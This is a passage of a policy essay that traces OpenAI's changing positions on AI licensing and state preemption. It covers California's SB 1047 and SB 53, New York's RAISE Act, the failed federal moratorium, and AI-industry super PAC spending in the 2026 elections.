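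The federal alternatives in Kwon's letter conflict with the testimony more clearly. He wrote that members of Congress had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and gave three examples that OpenAI supported. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research resources, and the third was for AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to pass a test. He did not mention a licence, a licensing agency or the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. A letter on why Congress should regulate frontier models was an obvious place to repeat Altman's request from 15 months earlier, if OpenAI still wanted it.

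SB 1047 addressed the dangers for which Altman had wanted a licence: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act without supervision. It left ordinary harms to other laws. OpenAI's best defence of its European lobbying, the distinction between present and future models, therefore does not work for its opposition to this bill.

OpenAI had requested a federal licence, and SB 1047 was a state bill with no licensing requirement, so the company was not opposing exactly what it had requested. But under the positions in its testimony and letter, frontier developers would have faced no binding safety rules until Congress acted, and OpenAI was no longer asking Congress for the rules Altman had described.

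### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047 without opposing the bill. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its main complaint was that the state could punish developers before any harm had occurred for departing from detailed guidance that the Frontier Model Division would issue. Anthropic thought this was too rigid because researchers were still working out good practice.

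On the day of Kwon's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom about the amended bill, which Anthropic (2024) described as halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. He wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though "we are not certain of this". He expected that Anthropic could afford to comply.

He saw three benefits. Companies would have to adopt a safety protocol and describe it truthfully, while at the time nothing stopped them from making misleading statements about their tests. A developer's liability for disasters would depend partly on the quality of its protocol, which would give it a reason to write a good one. And the prospect of liability would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

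Amodei still had objections, none of which Kwon raised. He worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred was "a vector for overreach". Wiener had also kept provisions that Anthropic wanted changed, including the short deadline for reporting incidents, the identity checks by operators of computing clusters, and whistleblower protections that it considered open to abuse.

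Amodei and Kwon agreed that the federal government was in theory best placed to handle national security, but Amodei feared that Congress would not act in time. He thought that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. For someone who believes that, an imperfect state law is better than waiting. Kwon did not say when he expected Congress to act or what should happen if it didn't.

Anthropic's support for the bill was limited. Silicon Republic still listed the company among the bill's opponents on 22 August, and the amendments it obtained had weakened the bill. Anthropic wanted to narrow the power to act before harm occurs, and providing that power is the whole purpose of a licence. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised the company's approach but disagreed with some of the changes. Unlike Altman, Amodei had not asked Congress for a licensing agency, so he had less inconsistency to explain.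 He had wanted tests before release, which the bill still required.

### Other supporters and opponents

Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, according to CalMatters (2024). Musk backed it even though his own company, xAI, was trying to build models large enough for it to cover.

Some employees of the companies that opposed SB 1047 supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported in September that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting the bill. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed it. The signatories were a tiny share of the staff, but people who build these models had little to gain by publicly contradicting their employers.

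Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta wrote that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Meta had more reason than OpenAI to worry about the details, because it gave away its model weights, while OpenAI ran its models on servers it could monitor. The bill's duty of reasonable care extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A developer did not have to be able to shut down copies outside its control, but it could still be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care over what they might do.

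The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also opposed the bill. In June, the start-up funder Y Combinator had organised a letter with more than 100 start-ups. It argued that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Very few start-ups would have trained a model costing over $100 million, so the direct burden on them was small. They had more reason to fear that a company like Meta might stop releasing the large open models they used to build their products.

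The Y Combinator principle works well for a hammer. It works less well for a catastrophe that only the developer could have prevented.

Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Kwon could therefore present OpenAI's position as one shared by prominent Democrats, most of them from California.

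### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he did not accept OpenAI's main argument. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) said that California had a role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

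Newsom's first objection was to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. This criticism is fair, because the fixed dollar amount would have prevented state officials from extending the law to a cheap model trained only on biological data, however dangerous it was. But the usual remedy for a law that misses some dangers is to extend it to cover them, and Newsom did not explain why leaving the large models uncovered as well would make anyone safer.

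He also complained that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that they applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. IBM had made much the same argument to the Senate in 2023, and Hirono's objection to it, that a developer cannot know in advance how people will use a general-purpose model, also applies to Newsom's.

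Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. That is a reasonable general aim, but he did not say what such an analysis would have to find before he would sign a bill. He was much closer to Kwon on the need to avoid "unnecessarily thwarting" the technology's promise, and he wrote that California was home to more than half of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

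In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true of a law that covers the wrong models. Wiener had a stronger complaint about timing, saying he would have welcomed this advice from Newsom's office while he could still change the bill.

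Newsom promised to keep working with legislators and experts, and convened a group of AI specialists whose recommendations Wiener used in SB 53, a narrower bill on transparency that the legislature passed in 2025, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

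## The case against prior approval and for overriding state laws in 2025

Less than six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI companies from any state law like it. President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office. He had also ordered a new AI Action Plan, and the White House was collecting suggestions for it. Chris Lehane, a former Democratic political strategist who ran OpenAI's global affairs, sent the company's suggestions.

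### The bargain OpenAI proposed in March

In the 13 March 2025 submission, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies cooperate with a federal body "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". They would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models in secure government facilities. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a reworked US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

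In return, the government would give participating companies classified intelligence about threats, protect the information they shared and make it easier for them to win federal contracts. It would also give them "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which had never become law.

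His main reason was competition with China. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong model, R1, in January, and Lehane took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow. He argued that state laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is probably true, but it is just as true of federal laws, including the licence that Altman had requested in 2023. The argument is therefore a reason not to burden American developers at all, and gives little reason to prefer federal regulation to state regulation.

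Lehane also complained of a "patchwork" and counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced by early March. But he asked for preemption only of rules on frontier model security, which would have left nearly all of the patchwork in place, because most AI bills deal with other things, such as deepfakes or automated hiring.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. It was therefore asking Congress for a law that would bind the states but not the developers. Lehane wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be accountable when they don't, but the scheme he described had no penalty for ignoring them. A company could still have released a model even if federal testers found that it could help design a pathogen.

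The proposal gave companies an incentive to cooperate, because any that refused would still have to obey state law. This makes it better than abolishing state rules unconditionally. But the incentive only works if states have rules that companies want to avoid, and in March 2025 no state had a frontier safety law in force.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* called the request bold but unsurprising, since Trump had ordered the plan partly to remove burdens on business. In the finished plan, published in July, the White House assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The White House could not grant the preemption itself, but it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money.

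### "Disastrous"

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by contrasting American entrepreneurial freedom with Europe's "command and control policies".

In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman did not ask for licensing, testing or any other safety rule. He wrote about data centres, scientific discovery and the first computer his parents bought him. He did acknowledge that AGI would create new risks, and said OpenAI was confident of reaching it "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029.

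*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) is a lightly edited record of the questions that followed. Cruz began the important question by attacking SB 1047, which he said would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state office that registers cars. He said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but both chambers of the legislature had passed it by large majorities before Newsom vetoed it.

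Cruz then asked how much it would harm America's chances of winning the race if the country went "down the road of the EU" and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

Cruz's question was loaded, because few witnesses would defend a process that the chairman had already called heavy-handed. He also misdescribed European law. The AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for official approval. Altman did not correct him. He later told another senator that OpenAI launched products late in Europe because of a "long process before a model can go out", although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

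Most of his explanation was about competition and had little to do with approval. He said that American companies needed computing power, algorithms and data, and that foreign products would win if rules on training data were uncompetitive or if chips were not made in the United States. He was also "nervous about standards being set too early", and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them.

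Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this answer with his endorsement of licensing two years earlier.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | An agency should license the most capable models | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Models should have to pass specific tests | The industry should develop standards first, and government may then adopt them |
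| Outside checks | Independent audits should be compulsory | Outside testers are a critical part of OpenAI's own process |
| Federal and state law | Did not discuss state laws | One light-touch federal framework, not 50 sets of rules |

Altman could say that he had never wanted a heavy-handed system, and that licensing a few extremely capable models is very different from a general approval process. But he could easily have told Cruz, in one more sentence, that he opposed prior approval for ordinary models and still favoured it for the most dangerous ones.

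His AGI forecast makes the omission harder to excuse, because by his own reasoning it should have made licensing more urgent. In 2023 he had told Hirono that licensing was for models approaching AGI, not for the models available then. If AGI was now less than four years away, those models were arriving, and Congress would need much of the remaining time to set up an agency.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said, but he added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. Two years of dealing with legislators in Brussels and Sacramento may well have changed his mind. He did not tell Schatz what should now protect the public from the self-copying models he had described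 to Kennedy.

He then compared AI to aircraft, saying that passengers do not test an aircraft for safety themselves because they want to be able to trust it. They can trust it partly because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before it carries anyone. That certification is a form of prior approval, so the comparison weakens the case against it. Brad Smith of Microsoft, who was on the same panel, had used aircraft certification in 2023 as an argument for licensing AI.

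Smith had also changed his position. He agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and said, "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states. But later in the hearing he said the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". He seems to have kept some of his 2023 position, though a review is not necessarily a licence.

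Altman doubted that even voluntary standards were needed. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether NIST needed to set any, the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He was much firmer when Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about a patchwork of state laws. He said it would be "quite bad" and that he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules.

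### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz ended by asking the witnesses whether they would support a "10 year learning period" for states, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman neither endorsed nor opposed the ten-year period. According to Lima-Strong, he said he was not sure what it meant, but that "one federal approach focused on light touch and even playing field" sounded great.

A few days later House Republicans added a clause to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The clause included no federal safety rule to replace them. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote.

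Cruz used the internet as his model, telling the hearing that in 1998 Congress had banned internet taxes for ten years so that state laws would not hold back online trade. The original ban actually lasted three years, and Congress kept renewing it. The shorter ban is a better precedent than the one he described, because Congress had to look at the results before continuing it. The comparison with AI is still limited, because a mistaken tax exemption is much easier to repair than a catastrophe caused by AI.

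In the Senate, the clause faced the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of bills that can pass with a simple majority. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described how Cruz's committee addressed this by requiring states to observe the moratorium if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme. A state with many unconnected rural homes would have had to choose between funding to connect them and its AI laws.

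The proposed moratorium divided Republicans. AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reported opposition from the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative members, and from 260 state legislators of both parties. It also cited a poll in which 50 percent of Republican voters opposed the moratorium and 30 percent supported it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, had regretted the lack of federal preemption for privacy in 2023. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it.

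The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost, so the margin is evidence only that this version could not pass, not that senators almost unanimously supported state regulation. Supporters of preemption kept pursuing it, and some of them, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a super PAC called Leading the Future, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

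### Amodei's answer to the moratorium

Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in a New York Times essay in June. He wrote that "AI is advancing too head-spinningly fast" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and he thought that AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years. According to *In 10 years, all bets are off*, he was "sympathetic" to worries about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but he called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument".

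Altman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same speed. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* reported that when a journalist asked him that month why his enthusiasm for regulation had dimmed, he said he had become "a bit more — jaded isn't the right word" about policymakers' ability to keep up with the technology. If he is right about policymakers, detailed rules written in 2025 would soon be obsolete. But a ten-year ban on state rules is also a decision by slow policymakers about a fast technology, and it would have been harder to correct than most. Altman's 2023 proposal for an expert agency that could change its tests was a better answer to the problem of speed.

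Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish their policies for testing them and reducing catastrophic risks, and to explain before a release what they had done to make the model safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did much of this voluntarily, but Amodei feared that companies might stop as their models grew more powerful and commercial pressure increased. Once in place, the federal standard could replace state laws on the subject.

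He therefore accepted preemption, provided that Congress passed the national rule with it. He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would be the "worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. *Anthropic's CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium* also quotes this phrase.

The proposed transparency rule was far weaker than the licence Altman had asked for two years earlier, because a company could have published an alarming test result and released the model the next day. It also suited Anthropic, which would have had to change very little, while less open competitors would have had to change more. Still, it would have put a legal duty on Anthropic, whose chief executive was proposing it, while OpenAI's March submission would have put none on OpenAI.

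### SB 53

Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier safety law, SB 53, was close to what Amodei had described. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment.

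Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks and warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

In SB 53, Wiener left out the parts of SB 1047 that had caused the most trouble: the annual audit, the required ability to shut a model down, and the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. A developer's main duty under SB 53 is to be truthful about its own plan and follow it.

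On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). In it, Lehane asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with the state's requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice, or when they make a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had done both. Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name.

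It is sensible not to require a company that has written a safety plan for the European Union to write a different one for California, and regulators in many fields accept each other's paperwork. But Lehane's wording went further, because a company would satisfy California's requirements just by signing. If the company then broke its promises, California would have to rely on European officials or CAISI to act. CAISI cannot fine anyone, since its agreements with developers are voluntary.

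The arrangements also serve different purposes. Under the European code, companies send their safety plans and serious incident reports to the Commission's AI Office, and publish at most a summary of the plan. SB 53 requires companies to publish the plan itself. A CAISI agreement usefully lets federal experts test a model, but it does not protect a California engineer from being fired for reporting a danger.

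Lehane's argument about expertise was weaker against SB 53 than it had been against SB 1047. He wrote that federal bodies could do tests that "a state simply cannot do", because some tests need sensitive information. But SB 53 does not require the state to test anything, and officials can check whether a company has published its safety framework without a security clearance.

The letter also undermined OpenAI's complaint about the burden. Lehane wrote that the European code already imposed requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, a company following the code had already done most of the work needed to comply with California's proposals.

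The next day OpenAI (2025) published the letter and warned in an accompanying post that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It compared California's choice to the Space Race, which it thought would have been very hard to win if state regulations had impeded work on transistors. OpenAI also claimed to have "consistently argued" for federal guidelines, citing its submissions to Newsom and Altman's recent testimony. It did not mention Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he called for federal licensing.

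*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical blog post (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), describes the letter as an attack on the core of SB 53. This slightly overstates the letter, which asked for an alternative way to comply, not a veto. But the alternative would have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main duties, so OpenAI's request did not amount to support for the bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It still preferred a federal rule but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

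OpenAI did not publicly endorse the bill before he signed it. Afterwards the company welcomed the law's provisions for harmonising with federal rules, which give it part of what Lehane wanted. The Office of Emergency Services can accept incident reports made under a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as California's, but signing the European code does not count.

Four weeks later, on 27 October, OpenAI made another submission to the White House. In it, Lehane (2025) recommended working with Congress to preempt state laws on "frontier model security and safety" for companies that partner with CAISI. OpenAI had proposed the same bargain in March, but California now had a law that it would displace. Lehane again complained of uncertainty from "state-based liability regimes", although SB 53 does not make developers pay for harm their models cause. OpenAI would ask California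 to strengthen the law in 2026, but it showed no sign of wanting this in October 2025.

### How much of a patchwork is there?

In its August post, OpenAI counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, though it blamed the danger on only "some subset" of them. Very few were about frontier safety. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind his state's frontier safety bill, went through eight such bills in a talk that summer, *Frontier Model Safety*. Four of them had already failed for the year or were about to. He warned that his quick overview might contain mistakes, but even if he had missed half of the frontier safety bills, the full set would have been less than 2 percent of OpenAI's total.

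Two states, California and New York, had enacted frontier safety laws by the end of 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
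| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York also requires developers to register with a new state office. A company can comply with both laws by publishing one safety plan and reporting every incident by the shorter deadline. This adds some legal work for businesses with revenue above $500 million, but far less than the 50 incompatible regimes Altman described to Lummis would.

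The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden. If ten states require incident reports and the shortest deadline is 72 hours, a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets all ten deadlines. Conflicting laws would be the serious problem, such as one state requiring developers to publish details that another orders them to keep secret. Neither Lehane nor Altman gave an example of such a conflict in frontier safety.

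A better argument for preemption is that the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so if New York banned a model, the company might have to change it for everyone, including people in Texas, who have no vote in New York. This nearly happened in a mild form. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that California had dropped. Hochul's amendments removed it, but companies had reason to worry that states might adopt different rules.

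That is a much stronger reason for Congress to write one national rule than to remove the state rules first. OpenAI's 2025 support for removing them first fits badly with its earlier call for regulation. In the October submission, Lehane wrote that national standards for frontier models were "still nascent" and that "federal regulations should not outpace consensus-based standards". He said any future regulation should have features such as flexibility and an expiry date. In the meantime, Congress would exempt cooperating companies from state safety laws without putting binding federal ones in their place.

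Someone who thinks state laws do nothing for safety could defend that order of events. The federal tests might well catch dangers that a published safety plan would miss. But in 2023 Altman had asked for tests that a model must pass, and OpenAI was now proposing voluntary tests, with a reward for any company that took them, whatever the result.

Like Kwon's letter against SB 1047, the October submission objected to a patchwork of state laws only in some policy areas. Lehane supported states being "laboratories for democracy" on child safety, AI education and job training, although fifty sets of child-safety rules could affect far more companies than frontier safety laws do.

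### The December order and three routes to one standard

After the Senate refused to override state AI laws, Trump tried to achieve some of the same goal by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set a policy of having a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. He ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money, which Cruz's committee had also chosen as leverage in June.

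The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. Judges would have to decide whether a particular law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law. There was no federal law on frontier safety for SB 53 to conflict with. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects. He did not give developers any safety duties in the meantime.

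By then Lehane was pursuing a single standard by more than one route. The most direct was an act of Congress, which he had requested in March and October. It had the strongest legal basis but was the least likely to succeed. In June 2026 Semafor was still reporting that the chances of passing any such bill that year were shrinking by the day.

His August letter proposed a second route, in which states would keep their laws but accept a company's agreement with the federal government, made through CAISI, as compliance. This needed no vote in Congress, but each state would have had to give up the power to enforce its own rules against the companies that mattered most, and California declined.

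The third route was to work with the states. Lehane told POLITICO in 2026 that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", with Illinois next after California and New York. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", since the states adopt matching laws and Congress later makes them national. Of the three routes, this one fits best with a call for regulation, because it leaves binding rules in force while Congress debates. It also weakens the case OpenAI made throughout 2025, since states that can copy one another's laws do not need Congress to prevent a patchwork.

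Lehane counted California and New York as early successes for this strategy. But OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and within a month OpenAI was asking the federal government to exempt companies from the law.

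## Campaign money and legal pressure from AI companies and their leaders

Lehane counted New York's RAISE Act as an early success for OpenAI's work with the states. Meanwhile, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund was spending millions of dollars to keep the law's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) compared the two efforts and argued that the constant in OpenAI's positions was "who holds the pen". But Brockman contributed his own money, so it is unclear how much this reveals about the company.

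### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, in 2024. Fairshake spent heavily against candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, also worked for Fairshake and had previously worked for the New York Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo.

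Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses federal filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm is an investor in OpenAI, and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife, Anna.

It raised very little after that. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, the filing through 14 October shows that the committee had received $75.98 million in total and had $23.82 million left. It had paid out $52.16 million, including $47 million to other committees. Most of those transfers went to the sister super PACs that buy the advertisements, Think Big (for Democrats) and American Mission (for Republicans). Adding up every committee's outgoings would therefore count the same dollars twice. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile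 based on the filings, puts the network's direct election spending at $37.3 million across 50 races.

In April the group claimed a much larger total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

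Leading the Future wants Congress to set one national framework for AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, as wanting a "smart national regulatory framework". That phrase leaves open whether states could set stricter rules, but the group's other activities suggest it wants to prevent them from doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and that Build American AI ran advertisements asking Congress to replace state rules with a national standard. Andy Barr of Kentucky, one of the candidates Leading the Future backed, wanted to bar states from enforcing their own AI rules.

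Voters would have learned little of this from the campaign advertisements. The Los Angeles Times described a strategy of talking about immigration or the economy, even if that meant not mentioning AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. The network supported both a Utah Democrat, praised in one of these campaigns because he had "fought back against MAGA", and a Texas Republican, promoted in another as a "MAGA warrior".

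The nonprofit Build American AI did not always spread its message about AI openly. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, by a critic of the industry, cites a WIRED report that marketing agencies had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the nonprofit's warnings about Chinese AI. It also describes how Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, caught the nonprofit paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship.

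### Brockman's money and OpenAI's policy

OpenAI gave its fullest answer in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the Brockmans' gift. The company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It called the Brockmans' support personal and said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

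Employees had pressed for such a statement. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, they confronted Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. The post reassured some of them, and one researcher said he disliked much of what he had heard about the group. But Transformer also reported that Lehane gave advice during the group's founding and that a political operative had described OpenAI as a funder. OpenAI and the super PAC issued denials.

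The Brockmans had been expected to give another $25 million in early 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Brockman told staff in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction. Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff. His message was about the trouble the group had caused inside the company. He did not say he had changed his mind about its aims, although he had said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending.

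Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Brockman's donation supported the opposing side, so treating personal donations as evidence of OpenAI's policy would lead to contradictory conclusions.

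Brockman, OpenAI's president, runs the company and speaks for it, and he signed President Trump's voluntary safety accord on its behalf in September 2026. The company has also used his private giving in its defense. The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations* reported that when a Trump ally called OpenAI "Woke AI", its head of marketing, Kate Rouch, pointed to a separate $25 million that the Brockmans had given to support Trump. OpenAI therefore cannot easily disown his other donations when they are unhelpful.

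In its June statement, OpenAI condemned "astroturfing", or passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one, but did not say whether it disagreed with Leading the Future about preemption. In October 2025, OpenAI had itself asked the White House to help displace state frontier safety laws for companies that cooperated with federal testers. OpenAI's own submissions are therefore better evidence of its position than Brockman's donation, which mainly shows what he was willing to fund.

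### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a state assemblyman, ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. His RAISE Act requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan, much as SB 53 does. Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the amendments she had negotiated became law in March 2026.

By 19 February a super PAC in the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's tracker page *Think Big* gives a final total of $8.16 million, so about $7 million of that came at least two months after Hochul signed the bill.

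Defeating Bores could no longer stop the RAISE Act, but it could keep him from writing a national version and warn other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that she thought the network wanted to scare lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The filings are consistent with her reading. Citation Needed's rounded figures show that the network spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, all of it against Bores.

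As usual, the advertisements avoided the subject of AI. They attacked Bores partly for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to US immigration authorities. Bores has said he left the company over that work. The charge was odd coming from this network, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among its early contributors, according to Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026).

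Campaign Legal Center (2026), which campaigns for stricter election-finance rules, filed a complaint in May alleging that two groups in the network, Think Big and American Mission, had unlawfully hidden the real recipients of their spending.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). More AI money went to supporting him than to opposing him. The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, together spent $21.3 million for or against him. Subtracting the $8.2 million spent against him leaves about $13 million, which Public First's network presumably spent in his favour. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

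Both networks became more cautious afterwards. The Intercept calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a November race was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost too, and that Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Public First's claim is overstated, because Democrats did well across the country and dozens of the network's candidates in safer seats won.

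### Anthropic and Public First Action

Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action to support AI safeguards. Its priorities include more openness about how frontier developers manage risk, controls on chip exports, and protection against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to Reuters, it opposes federal preemption.

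Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, partly citing the danger that powerful systems could act against their users' intentions and beyond their control (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July and said that both donations were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

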